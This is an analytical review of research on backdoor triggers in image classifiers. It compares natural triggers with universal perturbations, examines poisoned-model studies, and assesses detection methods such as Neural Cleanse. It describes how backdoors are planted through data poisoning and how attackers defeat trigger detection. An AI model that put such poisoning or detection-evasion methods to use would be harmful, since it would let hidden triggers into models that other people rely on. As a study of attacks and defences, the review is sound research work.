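Defences against planted triggers provide indirect evidence about natural ones. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly activate, since a planted trigger often depends on them, and then briefly retrains the network. When Tao and colleagues searched the pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers again, they found natural patches as effective as those found before pruning, so these triggers evidently do not need such neurons.

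STRIP, another defence, blends a suspicious image with many clean ones. A planted trigger tends to produce the target class in all the blends, so predictions that hardly vary are a warning sign. With natural universal patches, the predictions varied much more, and STRIP missed at least 20% of the altered images in 16 of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger exploits features the model has learned from ordinary images, so these features mix with those of the clean images. Both results are consistent with that explanation, though neither identifies the features.

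If the triggers do exploit ordinary features, the weight the model gives those features seems to add little to its accuracy. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with freshly generated patch triggers. The success rate of newly generated patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.1% to 91.0%. The retrained model may have stopped using the features, or it may still use them but give them too little weight to override the rest of the image. Triggers made from half of another image still succeeded every time, which is expected if they depend on that image's visible content.

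### Searching the model or searching the data

A search with access to the model finds whatever changes the model's score, whether or not it means anything in the data. For example, in the classifier that adds up 100 numbers, a perturbation could succeed by changing only 10,000 additional numbers that had random weights and no link to the classes. The same perturbation hardly affected a classifier trained from new random weights.

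A high success rate on one model is therefore weak evidence of a pattern in the data. Transfer to other models is better evidence, but it can mislead if their designs give the models the same weakness.

The number of values a search can adjust also matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples need less distortion as image resolution rises. In one comparison, the mean squared change needed to reach a chosen class fell by 96% between the lowest and highest resolutions. The paper leaves open whether such results stem mainly from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the structure of real data or properties of neural networks. A colour patch of 22 by 22 pixels has 1,452 adjustable values, which may partly explain its success. A search for a single word has much less freedom because the word must come from a fixed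 vocabulary.

Computing the perturbation from the data, without using a classifier, avoids the problem. In the example, the averages of the two classes differ by 0.4 in each of the 100 informative numbers and are equal in the other 10,000. The difference between the averages therefore gives the universal perturbation (−0.4, …, −0.4) on the informative numbers and leaves the meaningless ones unchanged.

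Mandal and colleagues follow this approach with ImageNet. They look for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, use statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance, and then test whether the remaining patterns change the predictions of trained models. The controls are essential in a dataset this large. With 1,000 classes and, say, 1,000 candidate patterns, there are a million pairs to check, and a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would accept about 1,000 of them by chance.

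The signals that passed shifted the models' predictions predictably towards particular classes. They did so more selectively than generic image corruptions, and they worked across different architectures. Mandal and colleagues point out that earlier methods for finding such directions generally optimised them against a model, either the one under attack or a substitute. Their method does not, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one network found by optimisation.

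The resulting trigger seems to be weaker. According to a summary of the paper on the document-sharing site DocShare, the trigger causes more false positives for the target class and raises its rank among the model's predictions, but does not consistently make it the top prediction. The patches of Tao and colleagues usually made the target class the top prediction. So statistical patterns in ImageNet can steer models by themselves, but they may not account for the full strength of an optimised patch.

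A pattern visible in the data can still be a strong trigger, such as the yellow circle that Khaddaj and colleagues used for the class "tennis ball".

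## How planting a backdoor changes a model's adversarial examples

Poisoning adds a planted trigger to the ordinary adversarial examples and natural triggers a model would have anyway. The planted trigger might leave those other weaknesses unchanged, or it might alter them so that someone who has never seen the trigger can fool the model more easily, or finds that its mistakes favour the attacker's class.

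### When an attack comes across the trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, write B(x) for the image x with the trigger added. A poisoned model classifies x correctly and B(x) as the target class, so B(x) is by definition an adversarial example of that model, with a perturbation of size ‖B(x) − x‖. This perturbation can be far larger than the usual budgets allow. For example, adding a white 3-by-3 patch to a black corner gives a perturbation whose L2 norm is about ten times the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

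The adversarial examples that an attack finds need not contain the trigger, and whether they do can depend on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In the small classifier, the planted number x₁₀₁ has a weight of −40. Before the poisoning, an attacker had to change each of the 100 other numbers by 0.4, for an L2 norm of 4. Afterwards, the smallest change by L2 norm that shifts the score as much raises x₁₀₁ by 0.94 and lowers each of the other numbers by only 0.02, for a total norm of 0.97. An attacker can therefore rediscover the trigger just by following the gradient. Under an L-infinity budget, the best attack changes every number by the same amount. The poisoning reduces that amount only from 0.4 to 0.29, and x₁₀₁ contributes less than a third of the effect.

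A deep network may not respond so gradually. Suppose the classifier's output didn't depend on x₁₀₁ unless x₁₀₁ exceeded 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₁₀₁ would then be zero at a clean input, and PGD would find the same perturbations as before the poisoning.

### New triggers from a poisoned model's adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues tested whether a stranger can take control of a poisoned classifier, given the model but neither the trigger nor the training data. Adversarial perturbations of a standard network look like noise to a person, so they first converted the classifier f into a more robust one with a technique called Denoised Smoothing:

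f_smooth(x) = the class c that maximises P[ f(D(x + η)) = c ]

Here η is Gaussian noise, and D is a separate network that removes noise from images. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f predicts most often across many copies of x, each with noise added and then removed by D. A perturbation has to survive this process to change the prediction, which favours large, coherent patterns.

Adversarial examples of the smoothed poisoned classifiers contained dense spots of colour, which were much rarer with a clean classifier. The spots mostly matched the colours of the planted trigger, except when the trigger was random noise. A person then picked a conspicuous spot and made a new trigger by cropping the spot or filling a square with its colour.

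The table shows how these patches performed on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes. The planted trigger was a square of 30 by 30 coloured pixels, and the new patches were the same size. MESA is an earlier automatic method that reconstructs a whole range of possible triggers. The random crops come from the same adversarial examples as the chosen patches.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Planted trigger | Patch chosen by a person | MESA | Random crop |
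|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Trigger hidden in training images | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Trigger hidden in training images | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The chosen patch worked better than the planted trigger in every row. The margins are rough, since the tests used only 50 images for two-class models and 200 for five-class ones, and the 89.2% is for the best of several patches. But the patches clearly work on images other than the ones they came from, so they are triggers in the usual sense. Sun and colleagues also attacked classifiers from TrojAI, a public benchmark, without knowing the exact triggers. The average success rate was 98.8% on the simplest set and 82.2% on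 the hardest, excluding triggers that act as filters.

Crops from perturbed images can work as triggers without coloured spots. When a classifier for pandas and aeroplanes had a black-and-white trigger, no coloured spots appeared, because pandas are also black and white. Two noisy crops from strongly perturbed images still worked as triggers 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger. The crops looked nothing like the planted trigger, which makes it harder to say that they worked by the same mechanism.

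An optimised patch can fool even a clean model, so the most important comparison is between poisoned and clean classifiers. In a study of 50 TrojAI classifiers, the fifteen participants knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors. The five who worked with smoothed adversarial examples made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. The rates were 80% and 5% for patches made from ordinary adversarial examples, and 8% and 3% for random crops. The group with smoothed examples also correctly identified 89% of the classifiers as clean or poisoned, compared with 68% for the group with ordinary examples and 52% for a third group, which saw only maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction.

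Sun and colleagues conclude that poisoning a classifier exposes it to attack by anyone with access to it. Their controls show that an effective patch is much easier to find by eye in a poisoned model than in a clean one. The controls don't rule out such patches in clean models, and Tao and colleagues used a gradient search to find a smaller, highly effective one on a clean VGG16.

### The backdoor direction

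Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, look for the backdoor in the network's feature space. They argue that many pixel patterns lead to the same region of that space, so an alternative trigger can work even after a defender has neutralised the planted one.

Let φ(x) be the list of 512 numbers that the network passes to its final layer. Abad and colleagues average φ over correctly classified clean images to get μ_clean, and over the same images with the trigger to get μ_trig. The backdoor direction is

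d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

The numerator is the average shift that the trigger causes. Dividing by its length leaves only the direction.

To check that d captures the backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d without changing any pixels. For each image, they measured the distance s that the real trigger moves its features, then shifted the clean features by α · s · d. At α = 0, the model gave the target class an average probability of about 7%. The probability reached about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1, where the shift is as long as the one the trigger causes.

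The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix W, so the shift adds α · s · Wd to the class scores. Wd has a large entry for the target class and small ones elsewhere, so the target's score rises linearly with α, which explains the smooth curve. It also limits what the experiment can prove, since any direction that strongly raises the target's score would give a similar result. The target was class 0, aeroplanes, and the average difference between real aeroplanes and other pictures might well have the same effect, even in a clean model.

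Abad and colleagues then searched for pixel perturbations that maximise

−L(f(x′), t) + β · ⟨φ(x′), d⟩

within an L-infinity budget. The first term is the usual targeted attack, and the second rewards features that lie far along the backdoor direction. They call this a feature-guided attack.

Abad and colleagues tested feature-guided perturbations on backdoored CIFAR-10 models after two kinds of repair. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes it to imitate the attention maps of a clean model. The repairs lowered the success rate of four kinds of planted trigger to between 8% and 21%, where chance is 10%, but feature-guided perturbations still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. Abad and colleagues infer that the repairs disabled the triggers but left the backdoor in place.

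### The missing attack on a clean model

That inference is doubtful, because the alternative triggers are computed separately for each image. They are targeted adversarial examples with an extra term in the objective, unlike Sun and colleagues' patches, which work on many images. Abad and colleagues define an alternative trigger as any transformation that usually makes the model predict the target class, so a procedure that attacks each image separately qualifies.

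Clean models are vulnerable to such attacks too. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary targeted PGD fooled Nakkiran's clean CIFAR-10 network 99.6% of the time. Abad and colleagues report success rates of 97% to 99% for targeted PGD at the same budget on CIFAR-10 models with three of their four backdoors. The two studies trained their networks differently, but these figures are no evidence that the backdoor made the target class easier to reach. Success rates of 63% to 87% after the repairs would not be surprising even if no trace of the backdoor remained.

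The feature term does not appear to help the attack either. Abad and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18 with three datasets and four backdoors, at a budget of 32/255. Targeted PGD matched or slightly beat the feature-guided attack in all twelve combinations. The guided perturbations were more closely aligned with the backdoor direction, but the alignment of the targeted PGD perturbations was broadly similar. Abad and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for different attacks to end up in it. However, at one point they define the region as all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. By that definition, every successful attack reaches the region, as does every correctly classified image of the target class.

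They tested the planted triggers on clean networks, where the success rate was near chance. This confirms that the planted triggers depend on poisoning but leaves open whether the alternative triggers do.

The fourth backdoor, Input-Aware, uses a network to generate a different trigger for each image. These triggers succeeded 88% of the time on CIFAR-10, but targeted PGD at 8/255 reached the target class only 22% of the time. A working backdoor therefore doesn't guarantee that small perturbations can easily move images into the target class.

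### Do untargeted attacks drift towards the target class?

An untargeted attack is a better test in one respect, because it accepts any wrong class. If it produced the backdoor's target class disproportionately often, that would be evidence that the backdoor affects the model's general weaknesses. Published results conflict on whether this happens.

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) first reported that a backdoored model tends to classify its adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class. The extended version, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reports the same result and builds a defence on it. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a clean model's adversarial examples were spread almost evenly over the wrong classes. When the model had a WaNet backdoor,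 whose trigger slightly warps the image, more than 40% were classified as the target class. The preference followed the target when the researchers planted the backdoor for each of the ten classes in turn, so it can't be a natural tendency towards one class.

Niu and colleagues also compared features just before the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a backdoored model's adversarial examples and triggered images was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the backdoor. The distance to a clean model's adversarial examples was 1.60 to 2.64. They suggest that an attack tends to activate the same "backdoor neurons" as the trigger. But many of the adversarial examples and nearly all the triggered images share a predicted class, which alone would make features this close to the output similar.

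A theorem for linear classifiers supports the explanation only in part. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images. The share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along P is then at least

a / √(a² + b²), with a = (√2 − 1) · ℓ‖P‖² and b = ℓ‖P‖² + √2 · K / (e^τ + K)

where K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates the clean data. Niu and colleagues read this as showing that the perturbation closely resembles the trigger. But b is always larger than ℓ‖P‖², so the guaranteed share stays below 0.38 however many images the attacker poisons. That corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the two. It is much more than chance, since a random direction among 3,072 pixel values would typically have a share of about 0.02. Still, a perturbation can satisfy the theorem with about 85% of its squared length in other directions.

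Abad and colleagues found no drift toward the target class. In their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target was among the classes that untargeted PGD reached least often, and with WaNet it accounted for only 1% of the adversarial examples. Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor region is not near most images.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, provide a third set of results, from models that they downloaded from a public benchmark. All three teams tested WaNet on CIFAR-10, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

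| | Niu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | Vision transformer |
| Images poisoned | 10% | 5% or 10% | 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Norms | L2 and L-infinity | L-infinity | L-infinity |
| Budget | Set separately for each backdoor | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | Not stated | 20 | 5 |
| Target classes | All ten | Class 0 | Class 0 |
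| Adversarial examples in the target class | Over 40% | 1% | 11%, 35% or 38%, rising with the share of poisoned images |

An even spread over nine wrong classes would put 11% in each. The poison rate can't explain the conflict between Niu and Abad, since both used 10%. The norm doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, though it could contribute, because an L2 attack can concentrate its budget on a small patch and an L-infinity attack can't. Niu and colleagues report the drift under both norms, and also with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Karayalçin and colleagues found it with the same norm and budget as Abad and colleagues. Pretraining isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Mu and colleagues saw the drift on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where they too started from ImageNet weights.

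The strength of the backdoor may explain some of the difference. The WaNet trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time in Niu and colleagues' model but only 60% of the time in Abad and colleagues' model, which was also less accurate on clean images (79% versus 94%). In the transformers, the drift with WaNet disappeared at the lowest poison rate. But Abad and colleagues also saw no drift with their white-square trigger, which succeeded 97% of the time.

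A decisive experiment would train clean and poisoned copies of each network from the same initial weights, using every class as the target in turn. It would then attack all copies with both norms over a range of budgets and compare how much the target's share rises from the clean copy to the poisoned one. Abad and colleagues used only one target class, aeroplanes, and their networks may rarely mistake other images for aeroplanes, with or without a backdoor.

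### Following the trigger through the layers

Even a clear drift would not prove that the perturbations use the trigger's mechanism. To examine this, Karayalçin and colleagues computed a backdoor direction r at every layer of the transformer, instead of only at the end, and measured its cosine similarity with the shift that an adversarial perturbation causes at that layer. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

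On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the results depended on the trigger. The table gives the average similarity in the eighth layer and in the eleventh, the last one measured. BPP is a backdoor whose trigger slightly coarsens the picture's colours.

| Backdoor | Share reaching the target class | Layer 8, reached the target | Layer 8, other classes | Layer 11, reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
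| BPP | 41% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| WaNet | 4% | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| BadNets | 8% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Perturbations that reached the target class followed the trigger's direction by the middle of the network for BPP and WaNet, but only near the end for the visible BadNets patch. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of the similarity near the end to the prediction itself, since images that the model classifies as the target resemble each other in the last layers. The same objection applies to the results of Abad and colleagues and Niu and colleagues, who measured features from just before the final layer.

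The contrast between triggers makes sense because a budget of 8/255 allows a faint change across the whole picture but not a bright patch, so PGD can imitate the first kind of trigger more closely. With most backdoors on CIFAR-100, only a few adversarial examples reached the target class, and Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the drift is largely confined to datasets with few classes. One exception was on Tiny-ImageNet, where 70% of the adversarial examples reached the target class when the backdoor used a faint trigger that varies from image to image.

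Counting how many adversarial examples drift to the target class is a poor substitute for looking inside the network. With WaNet, 38% of adversarial examples moved to the target on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on CIFAR-100, yet the average similarity in the eighth layer was lower on CIFAR-10 (0.23, with a wide spread) than on CIFAR-100 (0.70).

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the attack on images that already carried the trigger. On CIFAR-100, it changed the network's prediction back to the original class for roughly 20% to 50% of these images, although it could have ended at any of 99 classes. The network evidently retains much of the image's content even while the trigger determines its prediction.

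### Testing whether the backdoor was used

Similarity to a direction is still only a correlation. To show that their direction has a causal role, Karayalçin and colleagues removed it from the network's weights. For a unit vector r, they replaced each relevant weight matrix W with

W − r rᵀ W

so that the layer could no longer write anything along r. Over 33 models, this reduced the average success rate of the planted triggers from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a faint overlay on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded about half the time in one model.

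Removing the backdoor's direction would also test the claim of Abad and colleagues. If alternative triggers use the backdoor, the removal should make them much less effective, or at least force the attack to use a larger budget, but it should make little difference if they are ordinary adversarial examples. As a control, researchers would need to remove another direction that matters equally for the target class, such as the one towards real aeroplanes. Otherwise, a fall in the success rate might only mean that the class had become harder to reach by any method.

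A simpler control is to run the targeted attack on a clean copy of the model, and on the poisoned model with each of the other classes as the target. If the backdoor helps the attack, the attack should reach the backdoor's target class with a smaller perturbation budget on the poisoned model than on the clean copy. Success rates near 100% can't show this difference, so the experiment should measure the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

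As a different next step, Abad and colleagues propose looking for universal alternative triggers. In their view, a single perturbation that works across many images and models would be the strongest possible evidence that the backdoor region is a stable weakness of the model. Such a perturbation would be closer to a trigger than one made for a single image. But clean models also have targeted universal perturbations, so a universal alternative trigger would need the same comparison with a clean model.

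## Telling a planted trigger from a universal perturbation

A pattern that sends most images to one class could be a planted trigger or a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), and its effect on the attacked model doesn't show which. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by what the attacker has to do and by how a clean model responds to the same pattern.

### Proposed dividing lines

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls a UAP a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a backdoor in a model that nobody has tampered with. The paper names two differences. An attacker can choose any pattern as a trigger, whereas the model determines what a UAP looks like. Triggers also usually succeed more often than UAPs, especially in targeted attacks.

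Success rate doesn't reliably distinguish a planted trigger from a universal perturbation, since some natural patches work on clean models more than 90% of the time. An attacker planting a trigger can choose its pattern, but how freely depends on whether they can change the labels. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tried to plant an arbitrary patch in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 25 of 50,000 training images. The patch succeeded 88.1% of the time when they changed the labels, but only 2.6% of the time when they left the labels correct.

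*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* distinguishes backdoors from UAPs by scope. It describes UAPs as imperceptible changes to pixel values with no particular target class, which excludes patches, colour filters and warping. That description fits the original 2016 attack, but Park and colleagues later computed targeted UAPs, and an optimised patch differs from a UAP only in which changes the attacker may make. The distinction therefore depends on how broadly one defines a perturbation.

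Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors "weaker versions of UAPs" because the attacker needs more access, but the trigger can be much smaller, even a single pixel in an ImageNet model. Wang and Zhao (2025) add in *BackWeak* that a simple patch withstands real-world conditions far better than a delicately computed perturbation.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also distinguish between finding a feature in a model and introducing one, which is a distinction about cause. But an attacker can do both, by finding a pattern that already affects models a little and strengthening it through poisoning. Determining how much of the effect the attacker introduced requires knowing how the pattern would have affected the model without the poisoning.

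### The clean-model test

Wang and Zhao turn this into a formal condition. Let G(x) be the image x with the trigger and C_clean(x) the class that a clean model predicts. A backdoor trigger should satisfy

P[ C_clean(G(x)) = t ] ≤ δ′

for some small δ′. Because a clean model also assigns some unaltered images to class t, they define a "weak" trigger relative to that base rate:

P[ C_clean(G(x)) = t ] ≤ p₀ + ε, where p₀ = P[ C_clean(x) = t ]

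They typically set ε to 0.1, so on CIFAR-10, where p₀ is about 10%, a weak trigger may send at most about 20% of all images to t. They call the increase over p₀ the trigger's target gain.

In the small classifier that adds up 100 numbers, the target gain on a clean model is zero for the planted number x₁₀₁ and about 49 points for the universal perturbation.

The result depends on which clean model one uses. Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbation, for instance, rarely reached its target class on networks of a different design. A UAP that exploits the quirks of one network could therefore fail on a clean model and look like a planted trigger. Training a second new model, this time on the suspect data, would separate the two cases:

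| Why the pattern works on the suspect model | New model trained on clean data | New model trained on the suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted it in the data | No effect | Works |
| It exploits a natural feature of the data | Works | Works |
| It exploits a quirk of one network | No effect | No effect |

The second model helps only if the attacker poisoned the data, because changing a model's weights directly leaves no trace in the data. Training the first model requires a clean version of the training set, which someone who has downloaded a model rarely has. The test is therefore most useful to researchers who plant backdoors themselves and can train a clean copy for comparison.

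### Published triggers on clean models

Wang and Zhao applied the test to attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher. The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, hoping that other people's students will inherit the backdoor. Wang and Zhao reimplemented ADBA, an attack that optimises the trigger and the teacher together, and compared it with their own attack, BackWeak, whose trigger they designed to have little effect on a clean model.

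| Attack and dataset | Trigger's success on a clean teacher | Trigger's success on the tampered teacher | Accuracy on clean images, before and after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 90.6%, 73.8% |
| ADBA, 50 ImageNet classes | 1.2% | 90.1% | 74.1%, 27.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% | 90.6%, 88.0% |
| BackWeak, 50 ImageNet classes | 5.8% | 99.9% | 74.1%, 71.7% |

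On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger is a UAP by any reasonable definition, and tampering with the teacher added only about three points to its success rate. Under standard distillation, the tampering did not make the trigger more effective on students. It succeeded 95% to 96% of the time on students of the clean teacher and 92% to 96% on students of the tampered one.

On the ImageNet classes, the ADBA trigger passes the clean-model test, but the trigger explains only a small part of its 90.1% success rate. The target gain on the tampered teacher was only 17.6 points, which implies that this teacher classified about 73% of unaltered images as the target class. The teacher's low accuracy is consistent with this. A success rate can therefore combine the pattern's own effect, a planted link between the pattern and the class, and a general bias towards the class.

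Wang and Zhao also weakened the ADBA trigger by penalising its size. Once the trigger had no effect on a clean CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded only 8.1% of the time on the tampered teacher. They conclude that the attack depends on its UAP-like trigger. But the heavy penalty may also have made the trigger too faint for any model to learn.

The other attack, SCAR, aims for a teacher that ignores the trigger and students that respond to it, so that checking the teacher reveals nothing. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version that computes a UAP and then trains the teacher to classify images correctly despite it. With a budget of 32/255, the UAP had a target gain of 89.8 points on a clean teacher. It succeeded only 1.5% of the time on the modified teacher, but 84% to 88% of the time on that teacher's students. The training thus hid a weakness that clean models have, and the weakness returned in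 the students. When Wang and Zhao used BackWeak's trigger instead, it succeeded on the students only about 2% of the time. The simplified version leaves out SCAR's most computationally demanding optimisation, so the full attack may also plant a weakness that clean models don't have.

### A trigger that depends on tampering

BackWeak shows the opposite case, a trigger that does almost nothing until someone changes the model. The trigger doesn't need to be an optimised pattern. Wang and Zhao repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a plain white square of 5 by 5 pixels. The square had a target gain of 0.6 points on a clean teacher and succeeded 98.5% of the time after the tampering.

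The distinction matters when researchers evaluate defences, because an attack that survives a repair may work without a backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method that Abad and colleagues also tested, lowered the success of BackWeak's optimised trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.97% to 5.8%, close to its rate on a clean model, but also lowered the teacher's accuracy to 70.7%. Wang and Zhao argue that such a repair would not stop ADBA or SCAR, because their triggers fool clean models too.

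However, a weak trigger may still be related to the natural features of the target class. Wang and Zhao optimised their trigger to raise the probability of that class while keeping its success rate on the clean model near 5%. A success rate counts only the images that cross the decision boundary, so it misses smaller shifts towards the class.

In the classifier with 100 numbers, for example, subtracting 0.05 from every number lowers the total by 5 and raises the share of class +1 inputs classified as −1 from 2.3% to 6.7%. Averaged over both classes, the target gain is about 3 points, so this counts as a weak trigger, even though it is the universal perturbation at one eighth of its strength. The average change in the target's score would show the connection better than the success rate does.

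This natural component seems to help the backdoor pass from teacher to student. On the ImageNet classes, Wang and Zhao relaxed the limits on the trigger until its success on a clean teacher rose from 7.1% to 21.9%. Its success on a student rose from 42.8% to 88.8%, while its success on the tampered teacher was almost perfect from the start. Both networks' clean accuracy also rose slightly. They suggest that a stronger trigger already lies closer to the target class in the model's feature space, so the model can learn the backdoor while distorting its decision boundaries less.

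### Searching for an unusually small trigger

A defender who has only the suspect model can't compare it with a clean copy, but can compare its classes with one another. Neural Cleanse, a detection method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, works this way. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

E[ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) ] + λ · ‖m‖₁

As in Tao and colleagues' search for natural triggers, the first term rewards success and the second, weighted by λ, penalises size. Size here is the sum of the mask's values. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor with that class as its target. Researchers call this approach trigger inversion because the aim is to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

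The first term alone is the objective for a targeted universal perturbation, with a patch instead of an added vector. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch. They believe the method relies on an unstated assumption that patches that can fool clean models are large, while planted triggers are small.

The small classifier meets this assumption. The size of a change here is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers. Before the poisoning, lowering the score by 40 takes a change of 40, or 0.4 in each of the 100 numbers. Afterwards, it takes a change of 1 in x₁₀₁. Raising the score by 40 still takes a change of 40 if x₁₀₁ can't go below zero, just as a pixel can't be darker than black. Reaching class −1 then takes a change 40 times smaller than reaching class +1, so the search would flag class −1.

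A strong natural feature can make a class just as easy to reach. A yellow circle makes a clean ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", so the search could find a small patch for that class and raise a false alarm. The search may also miss a planted trigger if it settles on a large natural feature of the target class, such as an aeroplane's wings. The class then won't stand out.

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, try to avoid the second error by starting from a targeted UAP instead of a random pattern. They expect the UAP to follow the shortcut that the backdoor created. Their method computes a UAP for each class from a few hundred images, refines it to concentrate on the most important pixels, and compares the sizes of the refined patterns. In one CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor for class 0, the pattern for that class had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8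 for the other classes.

The table gives the number of models that each method flagged as backdoored:

| Models | Number tested | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 93 | 98 |
| Patch, ten ImageNet classes | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Latent Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The UAP makes little difference for ordinary patches. Xu and colleagues believe that Neural Cleanse missed some of them because it reconstructed class features. They give an example but don't report how many misses had this cause. The UAP makes a large difference for Input-Aware, whose trigger changes from image to image. A fixed pattern cannot reproduce such a trigger, yet the UAP search identified the correct target class in all 15 models, so it must have found alternative triggers.

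Neither method raised a false alarm on the 65 clean models, so natural features were not a problem in this comparison. With so few clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. All 65 were CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ImageNet test contained only backdoored models, so it couldn't show whether the methods raise false alarms for classes like "tennis ball", where a small object is strong evidence for the class.

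An attacker can also defeat the size comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a backdoored ImageNet model to resist the kind of patch that Neural Cleanse finds. The method's gradient search then no longer led to the small planted trigger, and the patch it found was larger than the one for a clean model. The trigger still worked 99.94% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

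### Triggers that combine both effects

In clean-label poisoning, the trigger has to compete with the real content of the target class, so attackers often design the pattern carefully. Some base it on UAPs, which makes it harder to attribute the attack's success to the poisoning.

The trigger in Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Checkerboard*, owes the least to any existing weakness. It makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly lighter and darker, and Yang and colleagues derived it without using a model or any images. They reasoned that a model will learn a pattern easily if it stands out from the natural variation among images. For a pattern δ of strength α, they measure this by

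(α² / 2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images. The inverse gives the most weight to directions in which images hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel lies in such a direction. The best standard classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example favours such directions too.

The checkerboard's formula doesn't refer to any class, whereas a targeted UAP depends on what the model has learned about its target, so the checkerboard would be expected to do little on a clean model. Yang and colleagues found that it succeeded 5.2% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier and less than 0.1% of the time on clean classifiers for three other datasets. After they poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images within a budget of 10/255, it succeeded 95.7% of the time. Ordinary errors on the clean CIFAR-10 classifier would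 put about 0.7% of other images in the target class if they were spread evenly. The 5.2% is higher than that, so the pattern may push images slightly towards the target class even without poisoning.

Yang and colleagues also poisoned the same number of images with other patterns of the same strength. Random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time, and a checkerboard of two-by-two-pixel squares succeeded 33.9% of the time. Neither the poisoning nor the pattern achieves much alone, so the 95.7% can't be divided into a fixed share for each. The trigger also can't be arbitrary with so few poisoned images and correct labels, because the attack then works only with patterns that the model learns easily.

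The trigger in Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack is closer to a UAP. It makes a classifier more confident about images that already belong to the target class, and Zeng and colleagues think of it as the class's most robust and representative feature. An ordinary targeted UAP has to move images from other classes across the decision boundary. The Narcissus trigger points further into the target class, so it may or may not be strong enough to make a clean model classify a dog as a bird.

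The Narcissus trigger succeeded 97.4% of the time with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. On a face-recognition task, poisoning three of 12,454 photographs was enough for a 99.9% success rate. Zeng and colleagues list a rate of 0.44% for the clean CIFAR-10 model, but they don't specify whether they applied the trigger. That model's ordinary errors would produce about the same figure, so we can't use it to determine how the trigger affects a model trained without poisoned images.

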